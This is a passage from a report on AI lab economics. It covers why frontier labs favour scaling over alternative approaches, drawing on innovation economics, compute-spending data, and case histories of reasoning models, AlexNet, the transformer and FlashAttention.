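To remove cannibalisation, Igami split each incumbent into two independent businesses, one that made only old drives and one that could launch the new drive. This closed about half the gap. In the published version, he attributes at least 57% of the gap to cannibalisation. Pre-emption pushed incumbents to move before demand took off, and without it the gap would have been more than 50% wider. The estimated share of remaining incumbents that adopted in a given year peaked at 37% around 1988, then fell to 1% because about a dozen firms already made the new drive and another would not have recovered its costs.

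Igami found little sign that incumbents were slow because innovation was harder for them. Their estimated cost of adopting the new drive was 1.99, against 4.60 for entrants. But he notes that the entrants' figure includes the cost of setting up in the industry, and that a firm that left could recover 4.00. Subtracting that leaves 0.60 for innovation itself, which is less than the incumbents' cost. Entrants may therefore have been better at innovating even though their total cost was higher, so Henderson and Clark's explanation is not ruled out.

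Igami studied incumbents that were late to adopt a product they knew would work, which is a narrower problem than reluctance to explore. Everyone in the industry knew that smaller drives were coming, and Igami took that shared plan as given. He also assumed that firms correctly foresaw demand and production costs. By contrast, a lab considering an alternative to scaling does not know whether it will work. The study is good evidence that cannibalisation can delay a large firm for years, but it does not show how large the effect would be on a research project with a one-in-ten chance of success.

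### Gambling from behind

An incumbent and an entrant can also differ in how risky a project they choose. Suppose a laggard is 10 points behind a leader on some measure of capability. Each firm has one more project, and all the customers will then buy from whichever is ahead. The leader's project is certain to gain 5 points. If the laggard also chooses a certain gain of 5, it stays 10 behind and earns nothing. It could instead choose a project with a 20% chance of gaining 20 points and an 80% chance of gaining none. The laggard should take this gamble, because although it gains only 4 points on average, it offers a 20% chance of finishing 5 points ahead of the leader.

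Whether the leader should play safe depends on the details. In this example, the sure 5 points give the leader an 80% chance of winning. If the leader takes a separate gamble of the same kind, it loses only when its own fails and the laggard's succeeds, so it wins 84% of the time. If it joins the laggard's project, so that both succeed or both fail, it stays 10 points ahead and always wins. Playing safe is best when it puts the leader out of reach. With a lead of 16 points, for instance, the sure 5 would take it to 21, more than the laggard could reach.

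*R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives sufficient conditions for a race in which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007), firms' choices affect the variance of their progress but not its average. In this model, patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind, but the paper also gives a condition under which both firms take risks.

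In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), two firms pay to stay in a race, and the one in front may win the whole prize at any moment. Each can make steady progress or take a risky option, whose average return may be better or worse. The follower always takes the risky option, however poor its average return, until it is so far behind that it quits. Without a risky option, it would quit as soon as it fell slightly behind. The leader ignores the risky option if its average return is no better than that of steady progress, and always takes it if the average return is much better. If the average return is only somewhat better, the leader takes the risk when its rival is close to quitting, because good luck then ends the race and bad luck still leaves the leader well ahead. The more valuable the prize is relative to the cost of racing, the higher the average return has to be before the leader takes the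 risk at every stage.

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with fixed research budgets that each choose between two research paths. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together. A leader far enough ahead would lose more from being caught than it would gain from extending its lead, so it wants to be on the same path as the laggard, while the laggard wants to be on a different one. If one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more often than the laggard does. The laggard accepts worse odds in order to be different, and on average it falls further behind. Cabral compares this to a two-boat sailing race in which the leading boat copies the other's course.

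Cabral's result changes if the better path is much better, because both firms then choose it. That case seems more relevant to AI, since most people in the field think alternatives to scaling are less likely to work. Cabral also suspects that the problem gets more complicated with more than two competitors, and there are several frontier labs. The leader can also copy the laggard only if it can see what the laggard is doing, which is easier when the laggard publishes its methods, as the makers of open-weight models often do.

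The models also assume that a firm's reward depends on its place in the race, and in most of them a follower that never catches up gets little or nothing. This is only partly true in AI, where a lab with little compute can earn money by selling a cheaper model to people who don't need the best one. Such a lab may prefer steady progress to a risky approach, while a neolab with nothing to sell has a stronger reason to take the risk.

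The models understate a laggard's reasons to try something else because they give both firms the same safe option. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute cannot scale as far, so its sure gain is smaller and it falls further behind each time both labs scale up. If the laggard's sure gain in the example were 1 point instead of 5, the gamble would also be better on average.

### When models last only months

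The replacement effect depends on the leader having lasting profits to replace. In AI, a model's advantage may last only until a rival releases a better one. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models an industry in which customers care about how good a lab's model is relative to the others, so each lab's progress reduces the value of what its rivals already own. In this industry, even the market leader loses value quickly if it stops investing. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. If they are right, a lab that stopped innovating would earn well below its present profit, and by the earlier calculation, little of the replacement effect remains when a rival is six months away.

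But a short life for the old product does not weaken the effect if the new one would have an equally short life. Suppose rivals overtake a lab every six months on average, whatever it sells. Its old product is then worth 100/2.1, or 48, and the new one 130/2.1, or 62. The lab gains 14 from switching and an entrant gains 62, the same ratio of 30 to 130 as in Arrow's argument. Reinganum also modelled a sequence of innovations in which each winner keeps its monopoly only until somebody develops the next one. A more inventive challenger soon replaces the winner, so leaders can invest too little even when turnover is fast.

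It therefore matters whether a new approach would outlast an ordinary model. The transformer has lasted since 2017, through many generations of models, which suggests that an approach can last far longer than any product built with it. But its inventors at Google did not keep the benefit to themselves. A lab that expects to share its next discovery in the same way would count only the months of advantage before others catch up.

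A more basic problem with applying the replacement effect to the choice between scaling and a new approach is that scaling also replaces the lab's current model. Suppose a lab earns 100 now, would earn 120 after scaling up, and would earn 130 if a new approach worked. It gives up the 100 in either case, so its current profits don't affect the comparison, and a successful new approach is worth 10 more than scaling. For an entrant that cannot afford to scale up, it is worth the full 130. The leader still has less incentive than the entrant to try the new approach, but this is because it can scale instead, and it would be true even if its current model earned nothing. Rapid obsolescence does not change this, since the lab keeps its ability to build another large model from one generation to the next.

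Balter, Huisman and Kort (2021) found that a monopolist whose project will have a short life invests as much as it otherwise would but waits longer for good market conditions. If the opportunity to invest may also disappear, the firm invests earlier and spends less. Their model is general, but the second case resembles that of a lab that fears a rival will make a technique obsolete before it can use it. Such a lab would make several small investments early and delay the large one.

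Not everyone thinks AI profits will stay short-lived, and Zhang and Zhang's own model includes a force that could make them last. A better AI model attracts more users, whose feedback helps the lab improve it. If this data accumulates faster than it goes out of date, one firm takes the whole market. That firm would resemble Arrow's secure monopolist, with a large profit to protect and no rival close behind. Zhang and Zhang tested their mechanisms in a calibrated simulation, not on the labs' accounts, and labs do not publish profits for each model. They also assume that the technological frontier advances at a constant rate set outside the industry, so no firm can speed it up by finding a new approach. It is still unclear whether the incumbents' profits are secure enough to make them complacent, and the labs' actual spending on research is better evidence than any of these economic models.

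## What holds the leading labs to scaling, and how much they still explore

Any established firm might hesitate to replace a product that sells. How AI labs raise money, which chips they use and what their researchers already believe give them further reasons to keep scaling up the method they know. Some of these reasons are good. The labs still do some exploring. For example, reasoning models, one of the biggest changes of recent years, came out of OpenAI.

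### Paying for a larger run

A lab seeking money for a bigger training run can show investors a forecast from the scaling law and what customers paid for similar improvements in the past, but for an untested approach it can offer only an argument.

Labs now commit such large sums that they need a forecast. In October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the company has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, and must pay however its business does. That is about 350 times what the neolab Discovery Loop raised in its first round. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the five largest contracts will cost about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice Anthropic's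 annualized second-quarter revenue.

These contracts do not force Anthropic to scale up its present method, because the chips can run any method that suits them. But the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it is betting that more compute will still be worth having then. The best evidence that it will be is the present method's track record.

Labs also have to satisfy investors in the short term. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. One of them, a start-up founder, said that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, so they have to manage investors' expectations and show growing revenue. The founder was explaining why labs would sell their best models instead of keeping them for internal use, but the same pressure favours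 research that leads to sales soon.

Money is not always that tight. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A lab with that much cash can pay for a $100 million trial without seeking new funding. The need for outside funding therefore helps to explain why labs make their largest bets on compute, but it does not explain well any lack of small bets on other approaches.

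### Chips and software that suit one method

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out how to train networks with several layers by the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to the work. These deep networks became practical only when researchers began to run them on graphics chips designed for video games. Hooker notes that a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores for an image-recognition task in 2012, and that another team did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

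Transformers suit these chips because most of their computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, which a chip can do in parallel. An unfamiliar operation usually runs slowly until somebody writes fast code for it, and few people will write that code before they know the operation is useful.

A good new design can look bad because existing chips run it inefficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training runs at 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. If an established design reaches 25%, and a new design needs half as many operations but reaches only 5%, the new design takes 2.5 times as long to train. A researcher who compared training costs would drop it. Something similar happened to capsule networks, a design for recognising objects that Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues at Google proposed in 2017. Two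 other Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, complained in 2019 that existing chips and software ran the networks' basic operation so poorly that it was hard to test them properly.

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. No single supplier can dictate its choices, but all four kinds of chip are good at the same type of arithmetic. The hardware lottery therefore handicaps approaches that need different arithmetic but hardly affects new ways of training the same kind of network. Reasoning models came from one such change in training, which may be one reason they spread so quickly.

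### What researchers work on

Research topics may have narrowed as well. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) used software to sort AI papers from a large public archive of preprints into topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread over the topics and how different the topics were from each other. It found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in the years before the study. Research involving companies was less diverse than academic research and more influential, judging by citations. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and compute, and did less work on other methods.

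The study used a public archive, so it could not include research that companies kept private. It measured the narrowing but could not tell whether it came too early, since a field should narrow if one method really is better. Companies have gained influence in the meantime. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. They counted who built the models, not what the research was about, so their figures are evidence of further narrowing only if company research has remained less varied.

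Field and colleagues asked interviewees whether there was a clear path to AI that could contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models. Researchers at the frontier labs mostly thought incremental improvements would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Participants said their colleagues tended to share their views, and some said labs attract people who already believe in the mission. In March's simulation, an organisation whose members come to agree quickly ends up knowing less.

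However, the lab researchers may be better informed. One of them said that people inside the labs had watched the arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, because only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and the question was about automating research, not scaling in general.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument that the labs are right to concentrate on compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, summarizes the essay's view as being that general, brute-force computation usually works better than trying to recreate human thinking from scratch.

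Sutton argued from the history of AI. Chess researchers tried to teach programs how strong players think, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves. The same thing happened later in Go, where learning from self-play also mattered. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical methods and then deep learning replaced systems that experts had designed around knowledge of the vocal tract or the edges of objects.

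Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling price of computation. Building in human knowledge helps at once and satisfies the researcher, but the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can make it harder to use more compute later. Meanwhile, general methods that can use more compute keep improving as it gets cheaper. He named two such methods, search and learning.

This is a strong reason to distrust clever approaches that work well on small models but cannot use more compute, and a weaker reason to stay with today's methods. Sutton's lesson is about general methods that can absorb compute, and the transformer is only one of these. In his examples, many experts had resisted the method that won, so a lab that took the lesson seriously would keep looking for other methods that scale. Sutton said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models, which depend on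 text written by people, may in turn lose to systems that learn from their own experience. His examples also played out over decades, while a lab has to set this year's budget at current prices.

The results of the past few years still favor scaling. Transformer's article notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon and that doubts about it rest largely on a hunch. Some doubters are eminent, including Ilya Sutskever, who calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field has now returned to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He has a stake in this view, because he runs a neolab whose success depends on it being right.

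### Are large runs too expensive to gamble with?

Epoch AI suggested another explanation in April 2026. Frontier labs do much larger training runs than compute-poor labs, so they lose much more when a risky technique fails, and they might tend to stick to proven recipes. Compute-poor labs have more reason to try risky techniques that could save a lot of compute.

But the saving also grows with the size of the run. Suppose a technique has a 75% chance of halving the compute a run needs and a 25% chance of ruining the run. On a $10 million run, it saves $3.75 million on average and wastes $2.5 million. On a $1 billion run, it saves $375 million and wastes $250 million. The gamble is worthwhile at any size if the chance of success is above two thirds, so a larger run is not in itself a reason for more caution.

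Lost time could be such a reason, because a ruined run may delay the next model by months. If the delay cost the large lab $600 million in sales, its average loss would rise from $250 million to $400 million, and it should refuse the gamble. A small lab with few customers would lose little from the delay and should still accept.

The leading labs seem to be under pressure to release models quickly. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI decided against a larger effort on GPT-5 because it would have taken longer and OpenAI was under market pressure. Epoch AI also found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and estimated that runs stop making economic sense beyond about nine months.

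Time can also count in favour of the gamble, because a run that needs half the compute can finish sooner. Time therefore counts against the gamble only if a lab loses more by being late than it gains by being early. That is plausible when rivals release their flagship models days apart and customers can easily switch, but nobody has measured it.

A lab can also reduce the cost of a failed run by stopping it early. If it could recognise a failure after a tenth of the run, it would lose only a tenth of the money, and the technique would be worth trying at any chance of success above about 17%. Some problems show up only later, though, such as a model that has a low loss but does badly at the tasks customers care about.

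The chance of success may also differ between the labs. A compute-poor lab can often adopt a technique that somebody has already tested at its scale, but nobody has tested a technique at the scale of the world's largest run. This lack of testing is a better reason for caution at the frontier than the cost of the run. It applies to the old recipe too, although that recipe has a longer record.

### What the research compute pays for

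So far, the argument has been about what labs have reason to do. Their spending on compute gives some idea of what they actually do. Denain and Wu compared three companies' total research and development (R&D) compute with the cost of the final training runs behind their released models:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
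| Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The R&D totals for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the compute each model took, chip rental prices and how efficiently the chips ran. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without it.

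The OpenAI figures are rougher. Epoch AI took the totals from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors, which included projections for the last months of 2024. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These assumptions put the cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is only about a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, so most of the money probably went elsewhere.

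Some of the rest is exploitation. Labs do derisking runs to check that a recipe will behave as expected before they commit to the final run. They also train series of small models to fit scaling laws, adjust the settings of methods they already trust, and use existing models to generate training data. The companies do not publish how many of their experiments test techniques that may well fail.

OpenAI's accounts give a hint of how much it explores. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI separated "training" compute, at $3 billion, from "research" compute, which Epoch AI estimates at $2 billion. If research meant exploration, it would make up 40% of the total. But Epoch AI does not know how OpenAI distinguishes the two categories, and its $2 billion estimate depends on a guess about how many years OpenAI spreads the cost over.

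The figures are more useful for judging whether a leading lab has enough compute to repeat a failed run. OpenAI's final runs together took less than a tenth of its R&D compute, while MiniMax's took more than a fifth. OpenAI could repeat a run more easily than MiniMax if it was willing to interrupt its experiments. On this evidence, the leader is better able to take the risk, which is the opposite of what one would infer from Epoch AI's argument about large runs.

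Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's filing that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, about 66%, went to training, research and internal use. A year earlier, that share was about half. Anthropic does not say how it divides the money between training and research.

This spending also means lost sales. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers, or almost seven dollars earned for each dollar of that compute. If extra capacity sold at a similar rate, each chip Anthropic kept for research would cost it several times the chip's rental price in lost revenue. This gives the company a strong reason to prefer research that will pay soon, even though it also has a strong reason to invest in the future.

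### How reasoning models came out of OpenAI

The clearest case of successful exploration by a leading lab took about three years. It began in 2021, when researchers at OpenAI published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Language models were poor at school mathematics, partly because one wrong step spoils an answer. The researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model to pick the one most likely to be right. With this checker, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered directly.

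In 2022, researchers at Google showed that large models solved more problems when the prompt contained examples with the intermediate steps written out. In 2023, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* found that a model that checked solutions worked better when trained on people's judgments of every step than when trained only on whether the final answer was correct.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. It also reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Labs now had a trend they could extend, so spending on the new approach began to shift from exploration to exploitation, as spending on larger language models had in 2020.

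Two features made this gamble easier for an incumbent. It built on existing models instead of replacing them, so success made OpenAI's earlier investment more valuable. It also took fairly little compute. In its estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that training the first reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the models they started from. This wide range is a guess, but it suggests that a lab could try the approach without giving up its next big training run.

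OpenAI lost its advantage within months as rivals, including DeepSeek, followed. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement, although OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before. As with its scaling-law study, OpenAI had funded a discovery that others could soon copy.

Epoch AI counts reasoning models as evidence that the labs with the most compute also find the big innovations. It grants that these innovations may not have needed much compute, and the 6-billion-parameter model of 2021 supports that possibility. OpenAI's success shows that a leading lab can explore well when a new idea fits what it already has. It is weaker evidence that such a lab can explore equally well when an idea would make its present models obsolete.

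### Other designs that large labs have tried

Large labs have also worked on approaches that depart further from the usual recipe. Google published RecurrentGemma in 2024. Most of its layers keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention to look back over all of it, which saves memory on long documents. In 2025, Google DeepMind presented Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that starts with a block of random tokens and refines the whole block in several passes, instead of writing one token at a time. Google's main Gemini 2.5 models were still transformers, according to their technical report from the same year.

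World models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change, including in response to an action, are a larger departure. Transformer's article reports that in early 2025 Google DeepMind announced plans for very large models that simulate the world. Meta built V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict a compressed description of a scene instead of every pixel. A robot using it could move objects it had not seen before on command. Yann LeCun, who championed this line of work at Meta, has since left to pursue it at his own company.

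V-JEPA 2 also shows that these projects are hard to classify. Its network is a transformer, which runs well on ordinary chips, and the novelty is in what the network learns to predict. Reasoning models are also transformers with a new training goal. This pattern fits the hardware lottery, which would lead labs to experiment more with training goals than with new kinds of arithmetic. It could equally mean that the transformer is a very good general-purpose network.

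None of these examples shows how much money the labs put into alternatives, and the number of projects is a poor measure of it. A leading lab could spend a small share of its budget on exploration and still spend more than a start-up. Epoch AI says that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If it used a twentieth of that on untested approaches, it would spend $2.5 billion, about twice what Discovery Loop raised in its first round.

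### Automated research as a way to explore

AI agents that do research could change the balance by letting a lab try many more ideas with the same staff. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to use AI to improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought $100,000 of compute might do work that would take $1 million in AI researchers' salaries.

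The gains so far are clearest where success can be measured with a number. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR proposes comparing this with what agents achieve for the same money. It calls the budget at which people become better value than agents the agents' "expenditure horizon". The larger this budget, the more of the work agents can usefully take on. Other developers have reported agents that beat their human baseline in the speedrun.

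Tuning a known recipe against a fixed score is mostly exploitation. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to exploration. They took the research questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, additional chips for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

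The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions close to those of the human authors, then rejected them after testing them on small data sets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. They finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

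In bandit terms, the agents ran trials too small to be informative and treated the results as final. A human lab can make the same mistake if it tests a technique only on small models, but the agents had time and money left for a better test. Fifteen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real bottleneck was telling good ideas from bad ones, and the case studies fit that view better.

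Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written the work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't fully explain them. But both models are older than the current flagships, and the team plans to test newer ones.

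If the weakness persists, automation will first make exploitation easier. An agent that can improve a known recipe around the clock raises the return on that recipe, while an agent that gives up on ambitious ideas within hours does little for the alternatives. If agents had better judgment, a lab could pursue many more long shots, because each would need little human attention, but it would still need the chips to test them. In 11 of the 25 interviews, researchers named compute as a limit on automated research, and an idea that works only at large scale takes a large experiment to confirm, whether a person or an agent proposed it.

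## Where the techniques inside today's models came from

OpenAI's reasoning models are a good example of a leading lab finding the next approach itself, but other techniques began elsewhere. Counting those techniques requires a clearer definition of "outside", because an entrant can be outside in three ways.

Researchers can be outsiders in different ways. Some work outside the large firms, at a university, at a small company or alone. Others pursue an approach that most specialists consider a dead end, and may do so inside a very large firm. Others have little compute. A doctoral student who speeds up the standard method has no large employer and few chips but belongs to the mainstream research community.

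Each kind of outsider has a different reason to find something new. Researchers outside the large firms have no profits to protect, so the replacement effect does not discourage them from innovating. In March's simulation, an organisation learned from members whose beliefs differed from the official ones, which is a reason to listen to people outside the dominant community. Researchers who are short of compute have the strongest motive to save it.

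### A catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, asked whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting researchers' compute. He went through the technical reports on two open-weight models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and on the earlier models they were based on. He listed 36 pre-training techniques the developers had used and looked up the paper that introduced each one.

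He then estimated how much compute each paper's experiments took by adding up the FLOP for every model the researchers had trained, including variants trained only to see what each component contributed. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, could do that much computation in 11 hours at full speed.

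About half of the 36 innovations took no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half of those with known hardware needed no more than the equivalent of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute, including American export controls on chips, would probably not slow this kind of progress much.

Nine innovations took a negligible number of FLOP. Most of them do the same calculation faster or spread it over more chips, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some are still out of reach for a small lab because they need many chips for a short time. For example, Nvidia's researchers used the equivalent of about 480 H100s to test one way of dividing a model among chips.

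Leaving out the nine innovations that took negligible compute, the FLOP behind each innovation also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. A dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much compute each year, so spending on the experiments nearly doubled annually. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, at least 1,500 times as much as the transformer paper. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the median innovation of 2028 to take 10^24 FLOP, with the same exclusion. At 30% of an H100's full speed and $2 per chip-hour, that would cost a little under $2 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford but few university groups could.

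Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, so his figures omit failed attempts. Many of the papers did not test their technique on a large model, and he did not count later papers that did. His totals are therefore a lower limit on the computing power researchers used, but not on what they needed, since people with fewer chips might have used less. He also left out post-training, the stage that produced reasoning models, and could not include techniques that closed labs keep secret. The catalogue gives the transformer the same weight as a method for deleting duplicate lines from training text.

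### Who introduced them

Barnett's table shows whether each innovation came from academia or industry, but it does not name the companies. This report's count, below, keeps his division and sorts the industry innovations by their authors' main employer.

| Source | Innovations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 7 | AdamW (Freiburg), FlashAttention (Stanford) |
| Large or well-funded companies | 22 | The transformer (Google), ZeRO (Microsoft) |
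| Small companies | 7 | Five from DeepSeek, rotary position embedding (Zhuiyi Technology) |
| Individuals working alone | 0 | |

Large companies account for 61% of the 36 innovations. Meta and DeepSeek supplied 11 of them, and Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Without those 11, large companies have 16 of the remaining 25, universities 7 and small companies 2, so the large companies' share hardly changes. The line between industry and universities is blurred, though, because Barnett classifies a method for running models with less precise numbers as industry work when its first author was a doctoral student at the University of Washington.

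Outsiders do better among the five innovations that Barnett lists for both models. The transformer came from Google, and ZeRO, which reduces the memory needed for training, came from Microsoft. The other three came from outside the large firms. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh adapted byte-pair encoding, a way of dividing text into tokens. Two researchers at the University of Freiburg developed AdamW, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters. Zhuiyi Technology, a small Chinese company, developed rotary position embedding, which tells the network how far apart two tokens are.

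The university work also used little compute. Six of the seven academic innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in less than two days at full speed. That may mean good ideas need little compute, or that universities can only pursue ideas that need little.

Tracing a few techniques from the first idea to large-scale use helps show who took the risk and who profited, which a count cannot show.

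### Neural networks up to AlexNet

Convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image, began at established institutions. Kunihiko Fukushima proposed an early version in 1980 at the Japanese broadcaster NHK. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Labs trained such a network to read handwritten digits, and it learned its detectors from examples. But by the 2000s most computer vision researchers believed that people had to design vision systems by hand, using their understanding of the task.

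Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described how strong this belief was in a new preface to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, republished in 2017. They wrote that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote the paper at the University of Toronto, where Hinton was a professor and the other two were his students. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025), Sutskever thought that neural networks would improve with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to train one on ImageNet. ImageNet, built by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, was a far larger collection of labelled photographs than any before it. Hinton credits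 Sutskever with the idea and Krizhevsky with making it work.

The network later called AlexNet had 60 million parameters, too many for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics card. Alex Krizhevsky split it across two video-game cards that sold for about $500 each, and training took five to six days. A simpler rule for computing each artificial neuron's output made training several times faster. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, which allowed five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

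Before AlexNet, a group in Switzerland led by Dan Cireşan had trained a somewhat similar network on graphics chips and won smaller contests with it. The Toronto team behind AlexNet built a larger network and tested it where sceptics could not dismiss the result. They reported that their results could improve simply with faster chips and larger datasets. These outsiders were therefore arguing for scaling, against experts who preferred careful design.

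They could make that argument because training a large network was cheap in 2012. Theirs was one of the largest convolutional networks anyone had trained, and they trained it on about $1,000 worth of graphics cards. A student today who thinks a frontier model should be ten times larger cannot afford to test the idea.

The new method soon replaced hand-designed vision systems, and Google bought the researchers' three-person company for $44 million, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025). The purchase was a cheap way to get an early position in deep learning, and it fits Salant's argument about firms that can buy a successful inventor.

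### The transformer

Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, initially for translation. Its attention mechanism came from academia, where Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention to translation networks in 2014. Their networks still processed a sentence one word at a time. The Google team removed that restriction, so a chip could process all the words at once during training.

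OpenAI used the design for a different purpose. In June 2018 it released the first GPT, which learned to predict text and then learned other tasks with a little more training. OpenAI called the first stage, pre-training, expensive because it took a month on eight graphics chips. OpenAI was then a small non-profit research organisation, and Google could easily have paid for such an experiment.

Google invented the transformer and, like OpenAI, scaled it up. It released BERT, which learned to fill in missing words, a few months after GPT, and in 2019 it trained a model with 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI led in scaling up models trained only to predict the next word, up to GPT-3, and in selling the result to the public.

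Former Google staff blame the company's size. In Bloomberg Opinion's *AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023), several scientists and engineers recalled that ideas needed approval from multiple layers of management when the transformer was created. The article estimates that Google had 7,133 people working on AI in 2023, while OpenAI had about 150 AI researchers. People who have left a company may exaggerate its faults, but their account fits Henderson and Clark's argument that an established firm's routines can hide the value of a new arrangement. Google also had a search business that a chatbot might have threatened, and the recollections are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

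Google kept little of the advantage because it published the design and all eight designers had left by 2023. One of them, Noam Shazeer, co-founded the chatbot company Character.ai. Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team, but in June 2026 he announced that he was leaving again, this time for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

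### FlashAttention

Tri Dao and his colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo introduced FlashAttention in 2022. Attention compares every token with the tokens before it, so a text of 10,000 tokens requires a table of up to 100 million scores. Earlier software wrote this table to the chip's main memory and read it back, which took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention divides the table into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory next to the processors, uses each block immediately and never stores the whole table.

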